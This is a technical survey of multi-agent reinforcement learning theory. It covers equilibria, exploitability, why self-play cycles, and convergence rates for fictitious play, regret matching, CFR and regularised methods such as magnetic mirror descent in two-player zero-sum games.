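# Multi-agent reinforcement learning at scale: sample use, convergence guarantees and the cost of self-play

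## Games, self-play and equilibrium

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Each agent observes its surroundings, acts and receives numerical rewards, and over many rounds it comes to favour the actions that brought higher rewards. Unlike in ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent's rewards also depend on what the other agents do, and those agents are usually learning too.

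The best-known results come from games. TD-Gammon reached champion level at backgammon in the 1990s by playing against itself, and programs that learned in much the same way have since surpassed human experts at Go, chess, poker and several video games. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu et al., 2024) notes that self-play can settle on poor strategies and needs a great deal of computation. It is partly an open question whether these drawbacks are inherent to self-play or come from how people have run it so far, and the answer depends on what "playing well" means.

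### Markov games and policies

The usual model is the Markov game, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 as the "stochastic game". *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) defines it as a set of agents, a set of states, a set of actions and a reward function for each agent, and the probabilities of moving from one state to another. At each step every agent picks an action, and their choices together form the joint action. The current state and the joint action determine the rewards and the probabilities of the next state. "Markov" means that the past matters only through the current state. Rock-paper-scissors is a Markov game with one state and one step.

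A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each situation the agent can observe. A single agent in a fully observable environment always has an optimal policy that is deterministic, but agents competing with each other may need to randomise. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, an opponent who works out a player's deterministic policy can win every round.

In a zero-sum game, such as chess or two-player poker, the players' rewards always add to zero. In a general-sum game they need not, so the players can have interests in common. A game has imperfect information when a player cannot see everything that matters, such as an opponent's cards in poker or the identity of an opponent's pieces in Stratego. Games with simultaneous moves, such as rock-paper-scissors, also have imperfect information because each player must choose without seeing the other's move.

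### Best responses and equilibria

A player's best response is the policy that earns the most against the other players' fixed policies. A Nash equilibrium is a set of independent policies, one per player, in which each policy is a best response to the rest, so no player gains by deviating alone. The game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other, shows how loose that condition can be. Each cell gives the row driver's reward, then the column driver's.

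| | Column stays on course | Column swerves |
|---|---|---|
| **Row stays on course** | 0, 0 | 7, 2 |
| **Row swerves** | 2, 7 | 6, 6 |

This game has three Nash equilibria. In two of them, one driver stays and gets 7 while the other swerves and gets 2. In the third, each driver stays with probability 1/3 and gets about 4.67 on average. If both swerved, each would get 6, but that isn't an equilibrium, because either driver could get 7 by staying.

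A traffic light could pick one of the three crash-free cells at random and signal each driver's move. Each driver would then average (7 + 2 + 6)/3 = 5. A driver who decides beforehand to ignore the light and always stay meets a swerving opponent two times in three and averages 4.67. Always swerving also averages 4.67, so neither driver gains by ignoring the light. This is a coarse correlated equilibrium, a distribution over joint play from which no player gains by committing in advance to some other policy. These equilibria form a larger set that includes every Nash equilibrium, and some simple learning rules provably reach it in one-step games.

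Players can still do badly when each follows a policy from a different Nash equilibrium. In the game of chicken, for example, both drivers may stay on course and crash. Two-player zero-sum games avoid this problem because all their equilibria give a player the same expected reward, called the value of the game, and an equilibrium policy secures at least that much against any opponent. This is why much of the field's careful measurement concerns these games.

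### Exploitability

Exploitability is how much a best-responding opponent wins on average against a policy, measured from the value of the game. Write p and q for the policies in the first and second seat, and u for the first player's expected reward. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, use this formula:

exploitability(p, q) = ½ × [ max over p′ of u(p′, q) − min over q′ of u(p, q′) ]

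The maximum is what a best responder wins from the first seat against q. The negated minimum is what a best responder wins from the second seat against p. Half their sum is the average over the two seats. Any advantage the rules give one seat cancels because it is added in one term and subtracted in the other, so the calculation doesn't require the value of the game.

Take rock-paper-scissors with 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie. Against "always rock" the best response is paper, which wins 1 from either seat, so the exploitability is ½ × [1 − (−1)] = 1, the worst possible. Against the uniform policy, which plays each action a third of the time, every reply wins, loses and ties equally often. Both terms are 0, and so is the exploitability. The uniform policy is the game's only Nash equilibrium. (Some papers report the sum over both seats, under the name NashConv, and their figures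 are then twice as large.)

An exact best response is hard to compute in large games because it normally requires searching the whole game tree. Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011), in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, worked on speeding this up for games as large as poker. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, describe the calculation as barely feasible for two-player limit Texas hold'em, which has about 10¹⁴ decision points, and infeasible for the no-limit version (10¹⁶⁰) or Go (10¹⁷⁰). They instead freeze the policy being tested and train an attacker against it, which turns the game into a single-agent problem that ordinary reinforcement learning can handle. The attacker may miss the best response, so its winnings give only a lower bound on the true exploitability.

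### Beating one's earlier selves

In self-play, an agent trains with or against current or past copies of itself. This needs no human experts, and when the players' roles are symmetric, experience from both sides can train a single policy. Self-play also supplies opponents of about the right strength. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues point out in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019) that an agent that already beats a weak opponent nearly every time gets almost no signal about how to improve.

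Self-play assumes that a version which beats the previous one also beats all the earlier ones, as Balduzzi and colleagues point out. Vinitsky gives the standard counterexample in *What's happening in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?*, a lecture at MIT. The starting policy plays 30% rock, 30% paper and 40% scissors. The best reply is to always play rock, the best reply to that is to always play paper, then always scissors, then rock again. The starting policy has an exploitability of only 0.1, while every later version has an exploitability of 1, even though each version from the second step on beats its predecessor in every round.

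An obvious repair is to keep the old versions and require each new one to beat them all. That isn't enough either, as three rock-paper-scissors policies show:

| Version | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Average win against earlier versions | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 30% | 30% | – | 0.1 |
| B | 20% | 60% | 20% | 0.04 against A | 0.4 |
| C | 0% | 60% | 40% | 0.02 against A, 0.16 against B | 0.6 |

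Version C has beaten every earlier version but is six times as exploitable as version A. An opponent who only plays scissors wins 0.6 a round against it. The training history included no such opponent, so the win record did not show this weakness.

In some games, players can be ranked by skill on a single scale. The Elo system, used in chess, gives each player a rating and assumes that the chance of winning depends only on the difference between two ratings. Where that model holds exactly, beating the latest version means beating all the earlier ones, and plain self-play improves the agent. Balduzzi and colleagues proved that any symmetric two-player zero-sum game splits into a transitive part, which follows such a ranking, and a cyclic part, so the practical question is how much of each a given game contains.

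Go strategies can mostly be ranked by strength, but not at every level of skill. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) proved that Go contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies, each beating the one before, with the first beating the last. In their construction, each player uses its early stones to encode an identity number, and the two then play to win or lose according to a prearranged table. This is not strong play. They hypothesise that such cycles are most common in the middle range of skill and become rarer towards the top, which gives the shape in the title.

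"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" sampled roughly 1,000 players per game, mostly search programs of varying depth, and simulated training among them. In a pure Elo game, training against a single opponent was enough to reach the best strategy. In most of the real games, training cycled when the pool of opponents was small and reached the best strategy once the pool passed some critical size. In a purely cyclic game, no pool was large enough. These results are decent evidence about opponents who try to play well in ordinary ways, but much weaker evidence about strange opponents. Top Go programs have lost to attackers built specifically to beat them.

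According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a general overview of the subject, self-play provably converges to a Nash equilibrium in zero-sum games with perfect information, but in other games it may cycle and produce policies that are easy to exploit. This distinction is fair as a first approximation, but the guarantee assumes that the learner eventually gets every position right, and a neural network that has seen only a small fraction of Go positions does not meet that condition.

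### The moving target

Suppose each agent learns on its own and treats the others as part of the environment. The odds of the next state s′, as agent i experiences them after taking action aᵢ in state s, are then

Tᵢ(s′ | s, aᵢ) = sum over the others' actions of [ T(s′ | s, joint action) × probability that the others choose those actions ]

The rules of the game fix the transition function T, but the probabilities of the other agents' actions come from their policies, which change whenever those agents learn. Agent i therefore faces a non-stationary environment, one whose behaviour changes over time, partly in response to agent i itself.

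In rock-paper-scissors, for example, rock earns 1 against an opponent who always plays scissors. When the opponent adapts and switches to paper, rock earns −1. A learner that averages its rewards over equal stretches of both periods values rock at 0, which is wrong for both periods. Stored experience becomes outdated in the same way, which is a problem for the many methods that learn from a memory of past play.

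Single-agent convergence proofs don't hold when several agents learn at once. Roughly, they show that a learner's estimates approach the true values because random errors average out as the learning steps shrink, which requires those values to stay fixed. A lone learner does cause some drift, since its estimates depend on a policy it keeps revising, but its environment stays the same. With several learners, each agent's environment changes as the others learn. According to Albrecht and colleagues, the usual conditions on step sizes are then no longer sufficient, and existing convergence results cover restricted classes of games and mostly specific algorithms.

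Without a convergence proof, independent learning sometimes fails and sometimes still works. Albrecht and colleagues describe an analysis of idealised independent learners in games with two players and two actions, where play settles at an equilibrium in some games but can be chaotic in others, including the Prisoner's Dilemma. In one of their own experiments, however, independent learners did well. Two agents had to collect two items on an 11-by-11 grid, one of which they had to collect together. Independent learners, each choosing among 6 actions, found the optimal 13-step plan and learned faster than a central learner choosing among all 36 joint actions.

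### Whether, to what, and how soon

A claim that some method "converges" can mean several things, and it helps to ask about them one at a time.

Convergence can refer to the last iterate, which is the final policy that training produces, or to the average iterate, which is the average of all the policies along the way. In fictitious play, an old method in which each player best-responds to the opponent's average past play, the current policy in rock-paper-scissors is always a single action, so it can never be the uniform equilibrium, but the average policy approaches it. Rudolph and colleagues note the practical drawback that anyone who wants to use the average policy must take an extra step to recover it.

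A flat learning curve doesn't show what the agents have settled on, because rewards can level off at policies that form no equilibrium of any kind. In general-sum games, even an approximate Nash equilibrium can pay far less than any exact one. Albrecht and colleagues construct a game whose only Nash equilibrium pays each player 100. Another pair of policies in that game pays each player 1, although neither player could gain more than 1 by switching alone. This cannot happen in a two-player zero-sum game, because if neither player can gain more than some small amount by switching alone, the rewards lie within that amount of the game's value.

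The textbook definition of convergence concerns the limit of infinite data, so a method can provably converge and still need more games than anyone could simulate. Sample complexity, the number of plays or steps needed to learn a policy of stated quality, must be proved or measured separately.

### Superhuman and unexploitable

A program is superhuman if it beats the best human players. In a two-player zero-sum game, it is near equilibrium if no opponent can beat it by much. A program can be superhuman without being near equilibrium, though news coverage tends to treat the two as the same achievement. Polaris, a program for two-player limit hold'em, beat professional players in 2008, but a perfect opponent would still have won roughly a quarter of a bet per hand from it.

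Timbers and colleagues measured the gap between match results and exploitability in Leduc poker, a game small enough for exact calculation. They trained a standard policy-gradient program, which adjusts its policy towards actions that did better than expected, and matched it against a program built with a method that provably approaches equilibrium. The policy-gradient program lost by 0.72 chips a game, which looked like a moderate difference in skill, but its exploitability was about 2.39 chips a game, slightly worse than a random player's.

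Low exploitability also does not guarantee wins. The uniform policy in rock-paper-scissors is unexploitable, but on average it only ties, even against an opponent who always plays rock. In larger games, opponents make many mistakes that lower their expected return even against an equilibrium player. Rudolph and colleagues observe that in complex games, low exploitability tends to go with reliable wins.

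Exploitability is not always the better measure, either. Timbers and colleagues give the example of a strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play. Its exploitability is the maximum, the same as that of a program that resigns every game, even though the first program plays much better chess. They suggest measuring how much training an attacker needs before it starts to win.

Researchers often choose which measure to report based on the size of the game. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which tests a new training method, reports exact exploitability for mid-sized games and uses head-to-head results instead for large ones.

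## Proofs for two-player zero-sum games

Several learning methods provably reach a Nash equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game small enough for a program to store a separate table entry for each decision. The most obvious form of self-play, in which each player keeps adjusting its policy towards higher reward, can instead circle the equilibrium forever or move away from it. Some of the methods that fix this guarantee convergence only for the average policy, others for the final policy, and others for the final policy in a slightly altered game. Most of the proofs also assume full feedback, meaning that after each round a player learns what every one of its actions would have earned on average against the opponent's current policy.

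### Why gradient self-play spirals outwards

In the game f(x, y) = xy, one player picks the number x to minimize f, and the other picks y to maximize it. The only equilibrium is x = y = 0. The game is closely related to matching pennies, in which one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. If the players show heads with probabilities ½ + x and ½ + y, the player who wins when the coins match has an expected reward of 4xy.

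Suppose both players follow the slope of f at the same time, with step size η:

new x = x − ηy
new y = y + ηx

Squaring and adding the two lines makes the cross terms cancel, which leaves

(new x)² + (new y)² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²)

The squared distance from the equilibrium therefore grows by a factor of 1 + η² at every step. With η = 0.1, the players are 64% further away after 100 steps than at the start. Smaller steps slow the spiral but never reverse it, because each step is at a right angle to the line towards the equilibrium. With infinitely small steps, the players would circle at a constant distance. Probabilities must stay between 0 and 1, so in a real game the players end up cycling near the edge of that range.

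The cycling extends beyond this example. In *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games*, Perolat, Munos and colleagues (2020) studied a family of learning rules called "follow the regularised leader". Each player adds up what every action would have earned so far, then picks the policy that maximises this total minus a fixed penalty for being too predictable. Holeček and Lisý (2026) explain in *NashDreamer* that one of these rules is closely related to policy-gradient learning. Perolat and colleagues proved that, in continuous time, play repeatedly returns close to its starting point. Their proof covers two-player zero-sum games with imperfect information whose equilibrium is interior, meaning it gives every action a positive probability. The penalty doesn't prevent the cycling because it stays the same size while the reward totals keep growing.

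### Fictitious play

Fictitious play, in which each player best-responds to the opponent's average past play, can be slow even in a small game. Suppose both players of rock-paper-scissors open with rock and switch only when another action has become strictly better. They play rock once, then paper 3 times, scissors 6 times, rock 9 times, paper 12 times and so on. The exploitability of the average policy is 6/46, or 0.13, after six runs (46 rounds) and 21/631, or 0.033, after 21 runs (631 rounds). About 14 times as many rounds cut the exploitability to a quarter, so it falls roughly as 1/√t, where t is the number of rounds.

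Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the average policies converge in every two-player zero-sum game, but her proof gives a very weak rate. According to *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (2025), the classical analysis implies an error of order t^(−1/(m+n−2)) after t rounds when the players have m and n actions. With ten actions each, that is t^(−1/18), so halving the error could take about 260,000 (2¹⁸) times as many rounds. Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that the true rate is always 1/√t.

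Both forms of that conjecture are now known to be false. Daskalakis and Pan, in *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play* (2014), showed that fictitious play can converge extremely slowly in a simple game where one player wins if both choose the same number. Their construction let an adversary break ties between equally good actions, so it left open whether fictitious play is fast under an ordinary tie-breaking rule. *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* showed that it can still be slow.

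In *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026) built, for every whole number k from 2 upwards, a game in which the error after t rounds falls only as t^(−1/k). Each game has (k+1)² − 5 actions per player, and no ties occur after a prescribed first move. For k = 10, each player has 116 actions, and halving the error takes about 1,000 times as many rounds. So although fictitious play always converges, no single power of t describes its speed in all games.

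Part of the trouble comes from the jumps between actions. *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* (2026) cites Harris's 1998 result that a continuous-time version, in which the players adjust without jumps, converges at the rate 1/T, where T is the length of play.

### Double oracle

Double oracle builds up a small game inside the large one:

1. Give each player a short list of policies, perhaps a single one.
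2. Compute a Nash equilibrium of the restricted game, in which players may only mix policies from their lists.
3. For each player, find a best response in the full game to the opponent's equilibrium mixture, and add it to that player's list.
4. Repeat until neither best response earns more than the current mixture.

In rock-paper-scissors, a list that starts with rock gains paper, then scissors. The equilibrium of the restricted game is then the uniform policy, and the method stops. Plain best-response self-play cycles through the same three actions forever because it responds only to the latest one.

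The double oracle algorithm stops only when no policy in the full game improves on the current mixture, so it ends at an exact equilibrium. It always stops, because a finite game has finitely many deterministic policies to add. That number can be astronomically large, however, and Zhang and Sandholm (2024), in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games*, proved that the algorithm needs exponentially many rounds in some games. Their bound holds under any tie-breaking rule for games described compactly by states and transition rules, but only under worst-case tie-breaking for games written out as a full tree, so the tree case is less settled. Each round also requires computing a best response, which in a large game takes a whole training run.

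### From low regret to an equilibrium

A player's regret is how much more it would have earned with the best single fixed policy in hindsight. A short calculation turns low regret for both players into an approximate equilibrium. Let the players use policies p₁, …, p_T and q₁, …, q_T over T rounds, let p̄ and q̄ be the averages, and let S be the first player's total reward. A fixed policy p′ earns the same total against the sequence of q's as it would in T rounds against their average, so

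first player's regret = T × max over p′ of u(p′, q̄) − S
second player's regret = S − T × min over q′ of u(p̄, q′)

Adding the two lines cancels S. What remains on the right is T times the quantity in square brackets in the exploitability formula, and hence

exploitability of (p̄, q̄) = (first player's regret + second player's regret) / 2T

*Scale-Invariant Regret Matching and Online Learning with Optimal Convergence* (Zhang, Anagnostides and Sandholm, 2026) points out that this is an equation, not just a bound. If each player's total regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, the exploitability of the average policies goes to zero. If the regret grows as √T, exploitability falls as 1/√T, so halving it takes four times as many rounds. The argument does not bound the exploitability of the final policies p_T and q_T.

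The game xy shows the difference between the players' final and average positions. Each step changes y by η times the current x, so the sum of all the x's equals the total change in y divided by η. The same holds, up to sign, with x and y swapped. With η = 0.01, the players are 65% further from the equilibrium after 10,000 steps than when they started, but the distance from their average position to the equilibrium is less than 3% of the starting distance.

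### Regret matching and counterfactual regret minimisation

Regret matching, which Hart and Mas-Colell introduced in 2000, keeps regret low with very little arithmetic. In each round a player:

1. computes what each action would have earned on average against the opponent's current policy;
2. subtracts what its own policy earned, which gives that round's regret for each action;
3. adds these numbers to a running total for each action;
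4. plays each action next time with probability proportional to its total, counting negative totals as zero.

In rock-paper-scissors, a player who starts with the uniform policy against an opponent who plays rock has regrets of 0 for rock, 1 for paper and −1 for scissors, so the player chooses paper in the next round. If no action has positive total regret, the player chooses uniformly. The variant regret matching+ resets negative totals to zero after each round, so the player can quickly return to an action that did badly early on. Both methods keep regret within order √T, and neither needs a step size.

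A game of many moves has far too many complete plans for regret matching to work directly. In poker, it would need a running total for every possible way of playing every hand. Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), which Zinkevich and colleagues introduced in 2007, runs a separate copy of regret matching in each situation a player can observe. *Efficient Last-Iterate Convergence in Regret Minimization via Adaptive Reward Transformation* (Ren, Wu and colleagues, 2025) sets out how CFR values an action. The calculation assumes that the player reaches the situation for certain, and weights each hidden possibility by the probability that chance and the opponent would bring it about. A player facing a bet, for example, weights each hand the opponent might hold by how often the opponent would bet with it.

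The central theorem is that a player's regret over the whole game is at most the sum of its positive regrets in the separate situations. If each of those grows as √T, so does the total, and by the equation above, the average policy's exploitability falls as 1/√T. This average must weight each round's policy in a situation by how likely the player's own earlier actions were to lead there, because a simple average of the action probabilities would give the wrong answer.

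This family has the best practical record on games that fit in a table. Variants of CFR solved two-player limit Texas hold'em almost exactly in 2015 and beat professionals at the no-limit version soon afterwards. Its main drawback is that it requires averaging policies. Fiegel, Menard and colleagues (2025) note in *The Harder Path* that nobody has a clear way to average neural-network policies, and Ren and colleagues add that training a second network to imitate the average introduces its own errors.

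### Optimistic updates

An optimistic learner acts as if the latest change in its rewards will repeat itself. In the game xy the update becomes

new x = x − 2ηy + η × (previous y)
new y = y + 2ηx − η × (previous x)

The small correction turns the outward spiral into an inward one. With η = 0.1, the distance from the equilibrium falls to about 61% of its starting value in 100 steps, whereas plain gradient steps raise it to 164%. With the correction, the distance falls to 1% of its starting value in roughly 900 steps.

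The usual proof bounds each player's regret by an expression of the form

regret ≤ a + b × (squared changes in its rewards, summed over rounds) − c × (squared changes in its own policy, summed over rounds)

In self-play, one player's rewards change only because the other player's policy changed. With a small enough step size, the positive term in each player's regret bound is no larger than the negative term in its opponent's, so the sum of the two regrets stays below a constant however long they play. The average policies then approach equilibrium at the rate 1/T instead of 1/√T. This argument depends on both players using such a rule. Against an arbitrary opponent, regret can still grow as √T because no negative term offsets the opponent's policy changes.

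Optimism also helps some methods that lack a step size. Optimistic fictitious play counts the opponent's latest action twice. *Optimism Without Regularization* (Lazarsfeld, Piliouras and colleagues, 2025) proves that the method's total regret stays constant in games with two actions per player and a unique interior equilibrium. In the paper's experiments, regret also stayed constant over 10,000 rounds in games with 15 actions each, but the proof does not cover games of that size.

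Predictive regret matching+, the optimistic version of regret matching, is among the fastest methods in practice, yet Zhang and colleagues describe a game with three actions per player in which its error appears to fall only as 1/√T. They trace the problem to the running totals. When the totals are large, one more round hardly changes the policy, so their overall size acts like the inverse of a step size. In this game, one player's totals shrink, that player's policy starts to change sharply between rounds, and the opponent's predictions become inaccurate. Zhang and colleagues fixed this by shifting the predictions so that the overall size of the totals never decreases. The error of the average policy then provably falls as 1/T, and the new version matches or beats the original on most of the benchmark games.

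### Penalties that damp the cycle

Regularised methods change the game instead of the learner's forecast. In the game xy, charge each player τ/2 times the square of its own number. The updates become

new x = (1 − ητ)x − ηy
new y = (1 − ητ)y + ηx

and the squared distance from the equilibrium changes by the factor (1 − ητ)² + η² per step. The first term pulls the players inwards and the second is the old outward drift. The pull wins only if

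η < 2τ/(1 + τ²)

With η = 0.1 and τ = 0.5, the factor is 0.9125, and the distance falls to about 1% of its initial value in 100 steps. With the same step size and τ = 0.05, the factor is 1.000025, so the distance grows very slightly.

A weaker penalty therefore requires smaller steps, which slow progress. The best step size is τ/(1 + τ²), which multiplies the squared distance by 1/(1 + τ²) at each step. At that step size, reaching 1% of the starting distance takes 42 steps with τ = 0.5 and about 3,700 with τ = 0.05, nearly 90 times as many.

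A strong penalty works well here only because it pulls the players towards (0, 0), which happens to be the equilibrium. In most games the equilibrium is elsewhere, so a stronger penalty speeds up convergence but moves the resting point further from the equilibrium. In the game (x − 1)(y − 1), whose equilibrium is (1, 1), the players converge to (1.2, 0.4) for τ = 0.5 and, more slowly, to about (1.05, 0.95) for τ = 0.05.

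For policies, the penalty usually measures the distance from a reference policy, such as the uniform one. The fixed point is then a quantal response equilibrium, in which players favour better actions but still sometimes play worse ones. In a one-step game with n actions and a uniform reference, the penalty for any policy lies between 0 and τ × ln n, so no player can gain more than τ × ln n by deviating in the original game. With three actions and τ = 0.05, that limit is about 0.055.

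#### Regularised Nash dynamics

Perolat and colleagues put the penalty into the rewards. Write π for a player's current policy and μ for its reference policy. In a one-step game, the player's reward for an action a against the opponent's action b becomes

reward − τ × log[π(a)/μ(a)] + τ × log[π_opp(b)/μ_opp(b)]

A player thus loses reward for choosing an action more often than the reference policy does, and it gains whatever the opponent loses, so the game stays zero-sum. They proved that the altered game has exactly one equilibrium and that follow-the-regularised-leader play, which cycles in the original game, approaches it exponentially fast in continuous time. In games of many moves, one version of the reward guarantees a rate proportional to τ. However, it divides the penalty by the probability that the other players and chance lead to the situation, which is awkward for a program that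 learns from sampled games. Without the division, the guaranteed rate is only τ times the smallest such probability, which can be tiny in a long game.

To remove the bias, the method repeatedly solves the altered game and makes the solution the new reference policy. This procedure is the core of regularised Nash dynamics (R-NaD). In the game (x − 1)(y − 1), each reset multiplies the distance from the true equilibrium by τ/√(1 + τ²), which is 0.45 for τ = 0.5, so six resets reduce the distance to less than 1% of its initial value. The penalty never has to weaken, so the steps do not have to keep shrinking.

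For general games, however, the proof by Perolat and colleagues that the sequence of solutions converges to a Nash equilibrium assumes that every equilibrium is interior, meaning that it gives every action a positive probability. They conjectured that the result holds without this condition but could not prove it. Equilibria in real games often give some bad actions zero probability. Holeček and Lisý call R-NaD provably convergent without mentioning the condition, which is more than the 2020 theorem supports. The theorem also assumes that the learner solves each altered game exactly before it resets the reference.

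#### Magnetic mirror descent

Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria*, put the penalty into the update instead, and proved convergence for learning in separate steps, not in continuous time. Their magnetic mirror descent calls the reference policy the magnet, ρ. If q(a) is the expected reward of action a against the opponent's current policy, the update is

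new π(a) ∝ [π(a) × ρ(a)^(ητ) × exp(η × q(a))]^(1/(1+ητ))

where ∝ means that the results are rescaled to add up to 1. The exponential raises the probability of rewarding actions, and the other terms pull the policy towards the magnet. Suppose a player has two equally good actions, a current policy of 80% and 20%, and a uniform magnet. With η = τ = 1 the next policy is 67% and 33%. An ordinary gradient step would leave the policy where it was.

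Their theorem requires a step size η of at most τ/L², where L is the size of the largest payoff. Each step then multiplies the distance to the quantal response equilibrium, measured by a standard divergence between probability distributions, by at most 1/(1 + ητ). Convergence by a constant factor per step is called linear. In the game xy, the largest step size the theorem allows is η = τ, and the distance shrinks by exactly the guaranteed factor of 1/(1 + τ²), so no faster rate can be guaranteed in general.

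These two facts determine how many steps a method with a fixed penalty needs to reach a given accuracy. An exploitability of about ε requires a τ of about ε and therefore a step size of order ε, so the number of steps grows as 1/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors. Ordinary regret matching has the same worst-case order, but with the fixed penalty the guarantee applies to the final policy, so there is no need to compute an average.

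For games with many moves, the theorem covers policies in "sequence form", which records the probability of each whole sequence of a player's own actions. Neural networks instead output separate action probabilities for each situation. Sokota and colleagues found that policies in this second form also converged in four small games, including Leduc poker, but they had no proof of convergence.

### Rates for the average and for the final policy

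A proof about the final policy is more convenient than one about the average policy, but it doesn't always prove faster learning. Some results concern the best iterate, which is the least exploitable policy so far. A program still has to identify that policy before using it.

| Method | Average policy | Final policy |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious play | Converges, at no fixed power of T | Can't settle on an equilibrium that requires mixing |
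| Regret matching, regret matching+ | 1/√T | Can fail to converge |
| Optimistic mirror descent | 1/T | Linear, at a speed that depends on the game |
| Alternating half-prediction regret matching+ | 1/T | Converges to one equilibrium; best iterate 1/√T |
| R-NaD with resets | Not needed | Converges if all equilibria are interior |
| Magnetic mirror descent, fixed penalty | Not needed | Linear, to a biased equilibrium |
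| Best possible with own payoffs only | 1/√T | T^(−1/4) |

Optimistic mirror descent generalizes the optimistic update used in the game xy. It converges at a linear rate, which is eventually faster than 1/T, but the constant factor by which the error bound shrinks at each step depends on the game and can be so close to 1 that the guarantee is of little use. Fiegel and colleagues cite a 2024 proof by Cai and colleagues that, for several such algorithms, no 1/T rate for the final policy can hold uniformly across games.

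#### Learners that see only their own payoffs

In the last row of the table, players receive much less information. They see the reward of the action they took, but not what other actions would have earned or what the opponent did. Fiegel and colleagues proved that learning in this setting is slower when the guarantee must hold for the final policy. They measured error as the root mean square of exploitability over the randomness of play. The average policy can reach 1/√T, but no method that controls the two players separately can guarantee better than T^(−1/4) for the policies actually played. At the slower rate, halving the error takes 16 times as many rounds instead of 4.

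Their argument uses a game with two actions per player. In equilibrium, the first player plays each action half the time, which makes the opponent's two actions equally good. An opponent facing this policy learns nothing about which of two slightly different games it is in. Let δ be the distance of the first player's policy from this equilibrium in a given round, and let ε be the difference between the two games. The opponent can tell the games apart only once ε² times the sum of δ² over T rounds is of order 1. If δ could stay large, the sum would grow as T, and the opponent could detect differences of order 1/√T. But the first player must also converge. If δ shrinks as t^(−1/4), the sum grows only as √T, and the smallest detectable difference is of order T^(−1/4). If δ shrinks faster, the smallest detectable difference is larger still.

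The bound is tight up to logarithmic factors, since Fiegel and colleagues give two methods that reach it. Earlier methods achieved only T^(−1/8). In one of the new methods, the players use a shared random number to decide in which rounds both explore and in which both play their best current estimate. The other uses a strong penalty and needs no averages, but the programmer has to fix the number of rounds in advance.

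This matters less when one program plays both sides, because it can observe both players' actions, estimate the whole payoff table and recover the faster 1/√T rate. Separate learners in a market or on a road often can't observe each other's actions.

#### Taking turns

Practical solvers usually update the two players alternately, so that the second player responds to the first player's new policy. In the game xy, this means computing the new y from the new x. The distance from the equilibrium then stops growing, but alternation alone does not make the players converge. With η = 0.1, the distance varies by about 5% for as long as play continues.

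Nguyen, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *On the Convergence of Alternating Regret Matching Algorithms*, studied a version of predictive regret matching+ that gives the prediction half its usual weight. They proved that, with alternating updates, the average policy converges at a rate of 1/T, the best iterate converges at 1/√T, and the final policy converges to a single equilibrium. They also constructed a game in which, from the same starting point, the method's final policy converges with alternating updates but stays a fixed distance from equilibrium when both players update at once.

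Nguyen and colleagues use half the usual weight because it is the only fixed weight that always satisfies the regret bound their proof relies on. On 15 benchmark games, the method performed about as well as the leading solvers. A superhuman program for a chess variant with hidden pieces uses the full-weight version with alternating updates as its equilibrium solver, but Nguyen and colleagues note that this version still has no general convergence guarantee of any kind.

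Other work from autumn 2026 studies closely related methods. *IR-PRM+ with Previous-Utility Prediction* (2026) addresses constant regret and best-iterate convergence. *Why Last-Iterate Scale-Invariant Regret Matching Converges Linearly?* (2026) and *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence of Single-Call Scale-Invariant Regret Matching* (2026) study linear convergence of the final policy. Theory for regret matching is quickly catching up with practice, at least for games that fit in a table.

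### The missing proof for a fading penalty

The natural way to get both speed and accuracy from magnetic mirror descent is to anneal the penalty, starting with a large τ and reducing it towards zero during training. The bias then fades while the early steps stay large. This provably works in the game xy. If τ and η are both 1/√t at step t, that step multiplies the squared distance to the equilibrium by t/(t + 1). Over T steps these factors multiply to 1/(T + 1), so the distance falls to 1% of its initial value after about 10,000 steps.

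That calculation is easy because the penalised equilibrium stays fixed as the penalty weakens. In most games it moves, and the learner has to follow it while taking ever smaller steps. The theorem of Sokota and colleagues covers a fixed τ and a fixed magnet, so it shows convergence to a biased equilibrium but doesn't cover a moving one. In 2022 they listed annealed penalties and moving magnets among the open problems. In September 2026, Holeček and Lisý wrote that they still knew of no convergence result for magnetic mirror descent with either. The regret-matching proofs of the following two months concern different algorithms and don't supply one.

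*Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians* (2026), from the same month, appears to contradict this. It credits Perolat and colleagues with showing that annealing the penalty leads to a Nash equilibrium. However, their 2020 paper proves convergence only for resetting the reference policy. It tests annealing only experimentally, and reports that the algorithm could diverge when the final penalty was low.

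A partial result makes the moving magnet look promising. *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) proves that the penalised equilibrium lies within a divergence of ε/τ of the magnet, where ε is the magnet's exploitability summed over both seats. The bound holds because players won't accept more in penalties for leaving the magnet than they can win by exploiting it. If the magnet is hard to exploit, the next solution must be close to it. The bound limits how far the magnet can move at each step, but it doesn't show that a series of moves ends at an equilibrium.

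In experiments with exact feedback on four small games, Sokota and colleagues found that annealing brought the final policy steadily closer to equilibrium, about as fast as standard CFR, though CFR+, which uses regret matching+, did better. Convergence was often faster still with a magnet that slowly trailed the current policy, but *EMAgnet* (2026) points out that this comparison covered only tabular games.

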